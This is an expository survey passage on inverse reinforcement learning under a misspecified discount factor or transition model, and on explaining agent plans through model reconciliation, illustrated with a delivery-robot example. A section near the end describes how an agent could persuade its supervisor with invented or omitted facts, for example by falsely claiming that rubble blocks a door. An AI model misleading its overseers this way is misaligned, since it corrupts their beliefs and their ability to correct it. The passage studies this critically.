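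The observer also needs a behavioural model, a rule that gives the policy an agent would follow for any given rewards. In the simplest model, the agent's policy is optimal. Under Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), so it usually takes good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when β is high. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

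Suppose the robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Its action gap at the fork is 2.48, so it goes far on about 92% of trips. An observer who knows β can work out the gap from that percentage. If the observer also knows that the near delivery earns 4 and that only deliveries earn rewards, it can infer that going far is worth 6.48 and use its assumed model to calculate the far reward.

| Assumed discount factor | Assumed success rate | Inferred far reward |
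|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.8 (correct) | 10 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 32.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 20 |

The observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 attributes the robot's patience to a strong desire for the far reward. This observer would expect the robot to turn down a guaranteed reward of 15 for an immediate attempt at the far delivery, which is worth only 8 to the robot. But a small error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the inferred reward by about 2%.

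### Measuring the error in an inferred reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, if any reward function is allowed, an arbitrarily small error in the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities can lead the observer to infer a very wrong reward.

A STARC distance measures how wrong the inferred reward function is by comparing how it and the true reward function rank policies. The calculation first considers all the reward functions that differ from each of these two only by potential shaping or by redistribution among next states, neither of which affects the ranking. From each set, it selects the reward function whose squared entries have the smallest sum and scales it so that this sum is 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

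The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any that prefers some policies to others. By the formula, two reward functions that both distinguish between policies are 60 degrees apart at a distance of 0.5, and perpendicular at about 0.71, so the paper is speaking loosely when it describes two reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated.

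The robot has only one choice to make, so the distance in its task can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. At γ = 0.9, near and far rewards of 4 and 10 are at distance 0 from rewards of 4 and 100, because both pairs favour going far. The first pair is at distance 1 from rewards of 7 and 10, which favour going near.

If the distance between two reward functions is small, someone who optimises one is guaranteed to lose little under the other, relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies under that other function. The guarantee is relative because the distance ignores the overall scale of the rewards.

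### No tolerance for small errors

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model ε-robust to an error if every reward function the observer might infer from the agent's policy is within ε of the true one, whatever the true one is. The inferred reward function must also be within ε when the behavioural model is correct, and the observer must be able to explain every policy the agent might follow.

They prove two negative results:

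- If potential shaping doesn't change the policy that a behavioural model predicts, the model is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, for any ε below 0.5. The only condition is that the agent's action affects the next state somewhere.
- If redistributing rewards among next states doesn't change the predicted policy, the model is not ε-robust to any error in the transition probabilities, for any ε below 0.5. An error for a single action in a single state is enough.

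Both results apply to all three common behavioural models. By contrast, the observer can be completely wrong about β, or about the size of the bonus for unpredictability, and still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Potential shaping leaves an agent's choices unchanged only at the discount factor in the shaping term. Shaping at γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which equals

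[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

At γ₂ the bracketed part does not affect the ranking of policies, but the term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough Φ makes this term outweigh the true reward.

Suppose three robots all have γ = 0.9. The first has the usual rewards. The second has the same rewards plus an extra 270 for setting out on the far delivery and −300 on the next step. The third instead has an extra −270 and then 300. These extra rewards are potential shaping, with a potential on the road of 300 for the second robot and −300 for the third, so they cancel at γ = 0.9.

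| Extra reward at the fork for going far | Extra reward on the road | Value of going far at γ = 0.9 | Value of going far at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.48 | 6.34 |
| 270 | −300 | 6.48 | 9.34 |
| −270 | 300 | 6.48 | 3.34 |

All three robots behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart. But at the observer's discount factor of 0.89, the second robot's rewards favour going far and the third's favour going near, so these two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart. Any reward function the observer infers is therefore at least 0.5 from one of them.

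Measuring the distance at the robots' own discount factor doesn't avoid the problem. Many reward functions fit the robots' behaviour equally well at 0.89, and some of them favour going near at 0.9. The observer can't know which to choose.

Skalse and Abate's proof uses a more extreme pair of reward functions, a shaping term and its negative with no other rewards. An agent with either one is indifferent between all policies. The result also holds without this indifference, because adding a large enough multiple of each term to any ordinary reward function brings the distance arbitrarily close to 1.

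Errors in transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a far delivery earns 110 if it succeeds and loses 400 if it fails, which still averages 8 at a success rate of 0.8. At a success rate of 0.79, going far is worth 6.40 with the usual rewards but 2.35 with these, so the optimal action differs. These rewards are less contrived than the payments on the road, since many real failures lose far more than a success earns.

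Skalse and Abate also give an example with a larger error, in which an agent moves around a grid whose opposite edges connect. The floor is slippery, so an attempt to go right takes the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left, so they are equivalent on the slippery floor. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery would take the first to mean that the agent likes going right, and the second to mean that it likes going left.

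### How realistic is the worst case?

An observer fails the robustness test if a single pair of reward functions violates it, even if the observer would do well in almost every other case. Under the STARC distance, no behavioural model that is continuous in the rewards is robust to small errors in the observed policy, even with the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. Observers who see a limited number of actions always make such errors. An observer who correctly assumes that the agent is optimal also fails the test for small ε, because two reward functions can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently.

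Limiting the size of the rewards is not enough by itself, even if rewards of 300 are implausible in a task where a delivery earns 10, because dividing every reward by 100 leaves the distance unchanged. The observer must also know that each choice makes a substantial difference to the return. If no reward is larger than 10 in size and every action gap is at least 2.48, the margin test guarantees that an error of up to about 0.0012 in a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

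Knowing which events can earn a reward helps more. The observer who inferred a far reward of 10.2 instead of 10 knew that only deliveries earn anything, which ruled out large rewards on the road.

Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may avoid their negative results. For example, if the true reward function is probably simple and the observer looks for a simple one, the behavioural model only needs to be robust for simple reward functions. But it is difficult to ensure that the true reward function is among those the observer considers. They recommend using IRL cautiously and checking the rewards it produces. In their longer study, they also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that making the models more accurate reduces these errors.

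A wrong discount factor can even be useful. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2025, consider an observer who sees N state-action pairs from an expert. The observer infers rewards with an effective horizon H, which may be shorter than the expert's horizon H_true, and follows the policy that is optimal for them. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

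loss ≤ 2RH² √( ln(|S||Π|/(2δ)) / (2N) ) + R(H_true − H),

where |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at the assumed horizon for at least one reward function in a broad class. As in the similar bound by Jiang and colleagues, a shorter horizon reduces overfitting to a small data set. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest inferring the discount factor along with the rewards. They added cross-validation to two standard IRL algorithms to do this, and their results on four tasks supported the theory.

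The second term of Xu and colleagues' bound goes to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because Xu and colleagues measure the loss in units of reward, so a mistake adds little to the loss when little reward is at stake. They also evaluate the policy in the expert's own environment, where the wrong rewards can still produce the right behaviour.

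### Watching the agent in several environments

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose the road is closed half the time, and the task ends when it is. The robot that gains 270 at the fork and loses 300 on the road would still go far, because it now has only a 50% chance of losing the 300. The robot with the opposite rewards would go near.

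In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the environments for demonstrations. Their observer first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimated rewards are reliable enough to guide the choice. From then on, it picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information about the rewards. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred rewards in any of these environments is at most roughly proportional to 1/n. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

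The guarantee requires that the rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights be bounded, and that the observer know the transition probabilities in each environment. The rewards must also depend only on the state and action. If they could also depend on the next state, potential shaping would leave behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities, so observing behaviour in new environments would not reveal the shaping.

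Villin and colleagues show that an expert who doesn't quite fit the behavioural model adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. If rewards are bounded, an expert whose discount factor differs slightly from the one the observer assumes is only slightly suboptimal. This suggests that a small mistake in the assumed discount factor adds only a limited error.

### Learning from an expert in a different environment

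Sometimes a learner has demonstrations from only one environment and must act in another. A self-driving car, for example, may have to learn from demonstrations in a different car. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows how often the expert visits each state but not the expert's transition probabilities. A standard IRL method looks for rewards and a policy that reproduce these visit frequencies in the learner's own environment.

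This method can copy the expert's accidents as if they were intentional. In one of the paper's examples, the expert tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step, but sometimes slips into one that gives −1 on every step. The learner never slips, so to match how often the expert visits each state, it deliberately goes to the bad state as often as the expert slips. If γ = 0.9 and the expert slips 10% of the time, the learner's policy is worth 7.2 instead of a possible 9.

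Viano and colleagues prove that the mismatch reduces the learner's value by at most γRd/(1−γ)², where d again measures the difference in transition probabilities. They call this bound tight based on the same example. In that example, however, the bound is 18, the whole range of possible values, while the actual loss is only 1.8.

The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control with some probability on each step and makes the worst possible move. The opponent's interference accounts for the expert's slips, so the learner doesn't have to imitate them. In the example, training against an opponent that takes control 10% of the time eliminates the loss.

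They tested the method in four grid worlds and in Objectworld, a grid where the reward depends on nearby coloured objects. At each step, the next state was random with probability 0 to 20% for the expert and 0 to 10% for the learner. The standard method did worse as the two environments became less alike, while the robust method stayed close to the best possible performance. The robust method could do slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise, because it guarded against a mismatch that was small or absent.

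The main comparison is somewhat biased toward the robust method because it uses the best-performing of four opponent strengths. In practice, the learner would have to choose the strength in advance. Viano and colleagues suggest basing this choice on a rough estimate of the expert's transition probabilities.

### Inferring what a person believes

A person may also act in the same environment as the observer but misunderstand how it works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such mistaken beliefs from people's actions in tasks with known rewards. They assume that people are more likely to take actions that look better under their own beliefs, and search for the believed transition probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. The observer can then use them to infer unknown rewards in other tasks.

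Observing a person in a single task with a known goal is not enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If the person is trying to reach a particular square, the belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they did. Observing them in several tasks with different goals rules out such explanations.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid, where each of the 49 squares was the goal of one task. The users mixed up the controls, for instance expecting "left" to move them down. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method recovered these beliefs accurately, especially when the mix-up was the same everywhere in the grid. More tasks also improved accuracy.

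A standard IRL algorithm failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed that the users understood the controls, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked much less well. This fits a 2018 theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that choosing the simplest joint explanation of an agent's rewards and behavioural model can always produce a degenerate one.

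In another simulation, the user had to steer an object to a target but ignored inertia, so they kept overshooting. The method correctly inferred that the user thought the keys controlled the object's velocity, when the keys controlled its acceleration.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their play best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used these inferred beliefs to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in an order that varied between players.

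| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I enjoyed playing the game" (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 5.92 |

With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both), and the spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%.

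The improvement is weaker evidence about what the players believed, because a spacecraft that moves more slowly may be easier to land whatever the pilot believes about the physics. The researchers also had no independent measure of the players' beliefs to compare with the inferred ones. The belief models were simple, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, and Reddy and colleagues expect larger models to need better ways to rule out false explanations.

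## Choosing what to explain to someone with a different model

An agent that knows what someone believes about its task can predict their objections and also tell them which of their beliefs differ from its own. A full list of differences would usually be too long, so the agent has to choose which to mention.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned the choice of what to explain into a search problem. A plan needs explaining when it is optimal in the agent's model but not in the listener's, and a complete explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model that makes the plan optimal there too. Many earlier planning programs justified a plan by reasoning from their own model, which does little to help a person whose model is different.

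Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Fetch has to carry a block to another location. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. It doesn't lower its torso separately, because tucking the arm does that as well. Someone who thinks the robot can drive in any posture will see the tuck as a wasted step. That person is missing three facts:

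- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Mentioning that driving requires a tucked arm is enough. Once the person knows this, they can't find a shorter plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation minimally complete because it makes the plan optimal in the listener's model with the fewest possible corrections.

### Explanations that later facts can undo

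Suppose the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they expect Fetch to lower it in a separate step, and the plan looks wrong again. The explanation and the new fact are both true, but together they leave the person more confused than before.

A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the listener learns about. For Fetch, it tells the listener that the robot has to lower its torso and that tucking the arm does this in one step. If the listener then learns that the arm must be tucked anyway, they have no reason to object to the plan.

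This undo-proof explanation is one fact longer than the minimally complete one and leaves out the fact that was enough before. Chakraborti and colleagues prove that an undo-proof explanation is never shorter than the minimally complete one, but it need not include all the same facts.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare both kinds of explanation to examples from teaching and medicine. Schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's, which works as long as the simpler theory explains what the pupils observe. A doctor who tells a patient more at each stage of a treatment must not contradict earlier explanations.

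### Searching for the smallest explanation

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the listener's model and makes one correction at a time, trying smaller sets of corrections before larger ones. It stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is optimal. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the listener would prefer.

The search for an undo-proof explanation starts instead from the agent's model and adds back the listener's mistakes to find the largest set that the agent can safely leave uncorrected. The explanation consists of all the differences outside that set. If a set of mistakes makes the plan look wrong, the search also rejects every larger set that contains it, because a listener with the larger set could arrive at the smaller one by learning a few facts. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, but with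 this rule the search had to expand only 32 to 128 of them in four block-stacking problems.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches by deleting random facts from the models of three standard planning problems.

| Planning problem | Differences between the models | Corrections in the minimally complete explanation | Corrections in the undo-proof explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
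| Planetary rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

In the logistics problems, nearly every difference mattered, so choosing carefully which ones to explain left out very few. Random deletions may also be quite unlike the mistakes people make.

The search for a minimally complete explanation slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. In block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, such as whether each action in the plan contributes to a later one. In two of the logistics problems, this version returned three corrections when the exact search found that five were necessary, so the listener could still have found a better plan.

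*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) proves that finding a small explanation is inherently hard. The agent can always explain its plan by disclosing every difference between the models, but deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that most researchers believe contains harder problems than NP does. Solving the problem requires finding a set of corrections and then ruling out every alternative plan in the corrected model.

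### The same idea for Markov decision processes

In 2019, Sreedharan and colleagues extended model reconciliation to MDPs. They describe each model by a tuple of parameters,

θ = ⟨θ_T, θ_R, θ_γ, θ_μ⟩.

Here θ_T contains a probability distribution over next states for every state and action, θ_R contains a reward for every transition, θ_γ is the discount factor and θ_μ is the distribution of starting states. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 distributions over next states and up to 40,000 rewards, but only one discount factor.

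An explanation is a set E of these parameters. Giving the explanation copies the agent's values for them into the listener's model and leaves everything else as it was:

θᵢ(updated model) = θᵢ(agent's model) if i is in E, and θᵢ(listener's model) otherwise.

The operation copies each distribution over next states as a whole, so the probabilities still add up to 1. If the robot corrects the success rate at the doorstep, the listener's chance of failure changes too.

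Communicating an explanation E has a cost, C(E), which can be higher for some facts than for others. E is a complete policy explanation if the agent's policy is optimal in the model updated with E. It is minimally complete if no other complete explanation has a lower cost. A complete policy explanation never needs to include the starting states, because an optimal policy must be best from every state.

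Checking a proposed explanation is easier for an MDP than in classical planning, at least if the MDP is small enough to write out in full, because it only requires ruling out single changes of action. But each additional difference between the models still doubles the number of sets of differences to choose from.

### Three listeners at the fork

Ada, Ben and Cleo see the delivery robot go far. They all know that the near reward is 4 and the far reward is 10, but they assume a discount factor of 0.7 instead of the robot's 0.9. They differ only in the success rate they assume for far deliveries, which is 0.8 in the robot's model. The table shows the value each person assigns to going far, before and after the robot corrects parts of their model.

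| Listener | Assumed success rate | No correction | Success rate corrected | Discount factor corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.8 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 2.21 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 6.48 |
| Cleo | 1 | 4.90 | 3.92 | 8.10 | 6.48 |

Ada has only the discount factor wrong, so correcting it is enough.

Either of Ben's two mistakes is enough to make going near look better, so the robot has to correct both. An explainer that tested each correction separately and kept only those that changed Ben's mind would discard both.

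Chakraborti and colleagues also give a looser definition of an explanation, which only requires the corrections to bring the plan closer to optimal in the listener's model. Correcting Ben's success rate does very well by that standard, because it reduces the advantage he sees in going near from 1.80 to 0.08, although he would still go near.

Cleo already agrees with the robot, so her minimally complete explanation is empty. But she agrees only because two mistakes offset each other, and she would object if she learned only the true success rate. The undo-proof explanation corrects her discount factor. Going far is then worth 8.10 to her, and still worth 6.48 if she later learns the true success rate. A robot that plans to tell her both facts should start with the discount factor.

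There can be more than one minimal explanation. Dan assumes a discount factor of 0.75 and a success rate of 0.6, so he values going far at 3.38. Correcting the success rate alone raises this to 4.50, and correcting the discount factor alone raises it to 4.86. Either correction is enough, and making the other as well would not undo it. If both are equally easy to communicate, the definitions provide no basis for choosing between them. Listeners may well have a preference, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

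The robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the listener expects. Going near would satisfy both Ada and Ben, but the robot would lose 2.48 per trip. Suppose it loses 1.5 for each fact it explains. Explaining is then worthwhile for Ada, who needs one fact. Ben needs two, for a total loss of 3, so for a single trip the robot does better to go near. If Ben will watch a second trip and remember what he heard, explaining is better.

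### Explaining only what the listener saw

A policy covers every state, including states the agent will rarely reach. The warehouse robot in the 2019 paper sometimes slips, so a full explanation of its policy may have to justify what it does after a slip. Someone who has only seen the robot cross the floor without slipping doesn't need that part of the explanation.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore define the weaker task of explaining only the observed behaviour. A set of parameters is a complete behaviour explanation if, in the updated model, every observed path has a probability above some threshold δ under an optimal policy. They set δ to zero, so each path only has to be possible. They suggest explaining policies when a person and an agent decide together what to do, and explaining behaviour when the person is just watching. Explaining a whole policy also assumes that the listener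 has seen all of it, which is realistic only when there are few states.

Explaining behaviour usually takes fewer facts than explaining a policy, but it can take more, because the person's model has to make the observed outcomes possible as well as the actions optimal. Suppose Cleo watches a far delivery fail. She accepts the robot's policy but thought that failure was impossible, so the robot has to correct her estimate of the success rate. That correction makes going far look like a mistake, so the robot has to correct her discount factor too. Explaining the failed trip therefore takes two facts, although Cleo needed none to accept the policy.

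A higher threshold can make the task impossible. The failed trip has a probability of only 0.2 in the robot's own model, so with δ = 0.3 the robot couldn't explain it even by disclosing everything it knows.

When listeners point out an action that puzzles them, telling them the facts about it may not help, because the mistake in their model may have little to do with that action. In the warehouse, telling the employee that the docking station recharges the battery doesn't help if the employee thinks the battery is full. The robot has to find the mistake in the employee's model.

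### A discount factor is a different kind of fact

Each transition probability or reward applies to a particular action in a particular state, so correcting one changes the values only of states from which the agent can reach that state. A correction to the discount factor adds only one parameter to an explanation but changes the weight of every delayed reward in the model.

One correction to the discount factor can therefore settle disagreements in many states at once, but it can also create new ones. Suppose the robot's task includes a second fork that differs only in its near reward, which is 7. Going far is worth 6.48, so the robot goes near. Ada wrongly thinks that far deliveries from this fork always succeed, but at her discount factor of 0.7 they are worth only 4.90, so she agrees with going near. If the robot corrects her discount factor to explain the first fork, she will value going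 far from the second at 8.10 and object to going near. A complete explanation of the policy must therefore also include the second fork's success rate.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard other facts are to explain, too. In the warehouse, telling someone that the robot slips on grey cells with probability 0.25 corrects the distributions for every action in every grey cell. "The discount factor is 0.9" is also a short message, but it will mean nothing to most people. It would be more useful to tell Ada that the robot gives a reward two steps away 81% of its full weight, rather than the 49% she assumed.

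A disagreement about the discount factor is also different because it may not involve a mistake. Whether it does depends on what Ada's 0.7 stands for. In the framework of Chakraborti and colleagues, the listener's model is what the listener believes about the agent's model. On this reading, Ada's 0.7 is a wrong guess about how patient the robot is, and correcting it shows her why the robot goes far.

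But 0.7 may instead be how much Ada values a later delivery. She can then learn the robot's discount factor, fully understand its reasoning and still want it to go near. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences can count as part of the model, so model reconciliation still applies, but it does not settle whose preferences should change. If the robot works for Ada, it should arguably adopt her discount factor rather than persuade her to accept its own. The same can be true of rewards.

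### Can the agent be wrong, and can the listener replan?

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions that model reconciliation usually makes: the agent's model is correct, the agent has at least an approximate copy of the listener's model, and both models are deterministic. MDPs drop the third assumption, and the paper relaxes it in another way, for an agent that is unsure what the listener believes. Its explanations raise the probability of the conclusion in the listener's model and conflict as little as possible with what the listener probably believes.

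Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) say that the agent's model may be wrong, but that the agent can only explain what it believes. Suppose far deliveries really succeed 40% of the time, as the listener thinks, but the robot believes the rate is 80%. Both use a discount factor of 0.9. The minimally complete explanation changes the listener's success rate to 80%, which replaces a true belief with a false one. A listener who then followed the robot's advice would lose 0.76 per trip. The robot is being honest, but the basic method gives the listener no chance to correct it. Sreedharan and colleagues leave that to a longer dialogue in which the agent may also have to revise its model.

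The definitions also assume that the listener can find the optimal plan in any model. Telling Ada that the discount factor is 0.9 helps only if she can work out that going far is now worth more than 4. In a large problem, a listener with the right model may still not see why the agent's policy is best. She would then need to hear about the long-term consequences of particular actions.

The 2021 paper suggests relaxing this assumption by requiring only that the agent's plan come within a small margin of the best plan in the listener's model. With a margin of 0.1, Ben would accept going far after hearing only the success rate. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether an explained plan has to be optimal. In the systems it studies, which mix discrete decisions with continuous change, finding an optimal plan is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every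 case.

If someone asks why the agent didn't follow a particular plan, the explanation may only need to change the listener's model enough that the agent's plan is better than that one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) instead searches for changes to the MDP that would produce the behaviour the observer expected. The robot could tell an observer that it would go near if the success rate were below 0.494, or the discount factor below 0.707. An observer who assumed a success rate of 0.45 would recognise the source of the disagreement without solving the MDP.

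### Explanations that persuade without being true

Every correction so far has come from the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that, without this restriction, an agent could give explanations it knows to be false. At the fork, lying would often be easier than telling the truth. Ben needs two true facts before he accepts the far route, but the single false claim that deliveries succeed 82% of the time would also persuade him, because he would then value going far at 4.02.

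In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot searching a damaged building. Its supervisor asks for a photo of the swimming pool and wonders why the robot plans a roundabout route. The honest explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead claim that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either lie is shorter than the truth and rules out every route that looks better on the supervisor's map.

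They call the claim about the missing door a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its own model, and the claim about the blocked door a lie of commission, because the robot invents something. An agent that may invent facts doesn't need a good plan. It can choose any plan and then look for a model in which that plan is optimal. But inventing a lie takes more computation than finding a true explanation, because the agent has no real model to guide its search and far more candidate models to consider.

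Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that an agent would not offer false corrections by accident, because someone would have to program it to consider them. This safeguard is weaker when the agent chooses messages from a list by their effect on listeners. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their 2019 method, which works this way, does not require the messages to be true, and they call the similarity between explaining and lying troubling.

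A lie may sometimes help a team, for example by saving time in an emergency. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe that people rely on white lies to get along, but doubt whether we want AI agents to tell them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where doctors once thought it acceptable to deceive patients but now do it less, partly because it erodes trust. They conclude that designers should either avoid such deception or get people's consent in advance.

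An agent that says only true things can still leave a listener with false beliefs. The minimally complete explanation for Cleo is to tell her nothing, so she still thinks that far deliveries never fail and might promise a customer that a parcel is certain to arrive. The undo-proof explanation doesn't prevent this either, because it corrects only her discount factor. That protects her agreement with the robot, but she still believes that the success rate is 100%.

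## Experiments on explanation between mismatched models

The robot can choose the smallest explanation for Ada or Ben only if it knows which discount factor and success rate they assume. But people can rarely write down their beliefs as an MDP, so researchers have tried to learn from people's reactions which facts clear up their confusion.

### Learning which messages help

In 2019, Sreedharan and colleagues replaced the listener's model with a classifier. The agent has a list of messages, each of which states something about its own model in plain English. People hear some of the messages, watch the agent move, and mark each transition (a state, an action and the next state) as explicable or inexplicable. The classifier L learns to predict these marks, with 1 for explicable and 0 for inexplicable. To explain a path to a new listener, the agent picks the set of messages M that minimises

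C(M) + α Σ [1 − L(s, a, s′, M)],

where C(M) is the cost of communicating the messages, the sum counts the transitions that would still puzzle the listener, and α is the penalty for each of them.

Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each message and α is 1.5. Ada needs only one message, about the discount factor, so explaining is better than leaving her puzzled. Ben needs two messages, for a penalty of 2, so the robot says nothing to him. It would explain only if α were above 2.

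The method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter and that new listeners have similar beliefs to the people who supplied the labels. Ada and Cleo both accept the far route once they know the discount factor, so a classifier trained on Ada, Ben and Cleo together would probably predict that this message alone is enough for everybody, but Ben would still object. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting people into groups, training a classifier for each, and working out a new listener's group from their reactions.

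The first experiments used simulated listeners in three tasks: Taxi, where a taxi collects and delivers passengers on a 6 × 6 grid; Four Rooms, where an agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal; and the warehouse, also 9 × 9. Each listener's model was a copy of the robot's with three randomly chosen parameters set to random values. The parameters that could change included the positions of goals or boxes, the penalty for each step and, in all three tasks, the discount factor. Each parameter had its own message. A listener marked a transition as inexplicable if the action wasn't optimal in the listener's updated model, or if the next state was impossible in that model.

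The classifier was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, here about the state, the action and the messages so far. For each listener in Four Rooms and the warehouse, the tree learned from 900 labelled examples and was tested on 100 others. Taxi took longer to solve, so its trees learned from about 220 examples and were tested on about 28. After 20 such tests per task, the researchers concluded that even a simple tree could easily learn how messages change the labels. The test was easy, though, because each tree learned from a single, perfectly consistent listener. The researchers averaged the accuracy over all the listeners in a task, so the results don't show whether a wrong discount factor is harder to learn about than a wrong box position.

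A user study then tested whether real people's labels are regular enough to learn from. The 45 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They watched the warehouse robot, which had a full battery, carry a fragile box. They had first learned that the robot visits the station when its battery is low, that a green sign means a full battery, that the robot can't pass through racks and that it should take the shortest route. The instructions left out the rule that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, so the robot's detour there looked pointless. Each person labelled eight paths and, after the first, received messages in random order from a list of seven.

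The researchers dropped seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first path, which left 38. A decision tree trained on their labels had an average accuracy of 0.935 in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. The tree predicted that the visit to the station would puzzle people who had heard no messages, and that one message saying fragile boxes need inspection there would be enough to explain it. People could work out for themselves that the box must be fragile. The minimally complete explanation is longer because its formal definition doesn't assume that listeners can fill in missing facts.

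The figure of 0.935 is hard to interpret without knowing how often people were puzzled. If they accepted 90% of transitions, a classifier that always predicted "explicable" would score 0.9. The prediction about the single message is also based on few people. With seven messages in random order, only about five of the 38 would have heard that one first, and the researchers didn't test it alone on a new group.

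The tree also predicted that nobody would find the robot's slips puzzling. This prediction may not hold for failures that matter, because few people saw a slip before hearing that the robot could slip, and a slip only tilted the robot's picture without delaying the robot.

Sreedharan and colleagues gave all participants the same background to test whether similar people respond to messages in similar ways. They did not test people with different discount factors.

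### How people explain and judge plans

Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people would choose the explanations that the theory recommends. They used a mock search-and-rescue task in which a robot inside a damaged building and its human commander agreed about the goal and the cost of a route, and differed only in their maps of the rubble.

In one study, 22 students played the robot, and each had to justify 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve of the students only had to make sure the teammate would see the route as correct and optimal, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find short explanations, but they don't seem to try unless asked. The researchers had expected both groups to prefer short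 explanations. They suggest that length didn't matter to the first group because the maps had too few differences and the students had too much time.

Most of the students agreed that map corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient. Some added a cost comparison with a particular alternative route. Others left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching the robot get through, just as the warehouse users could infer that the box was fragile. The instructions had steered the students towards correcting the map, so the study can't show that people would use map corrections to explain themselves unprompted.

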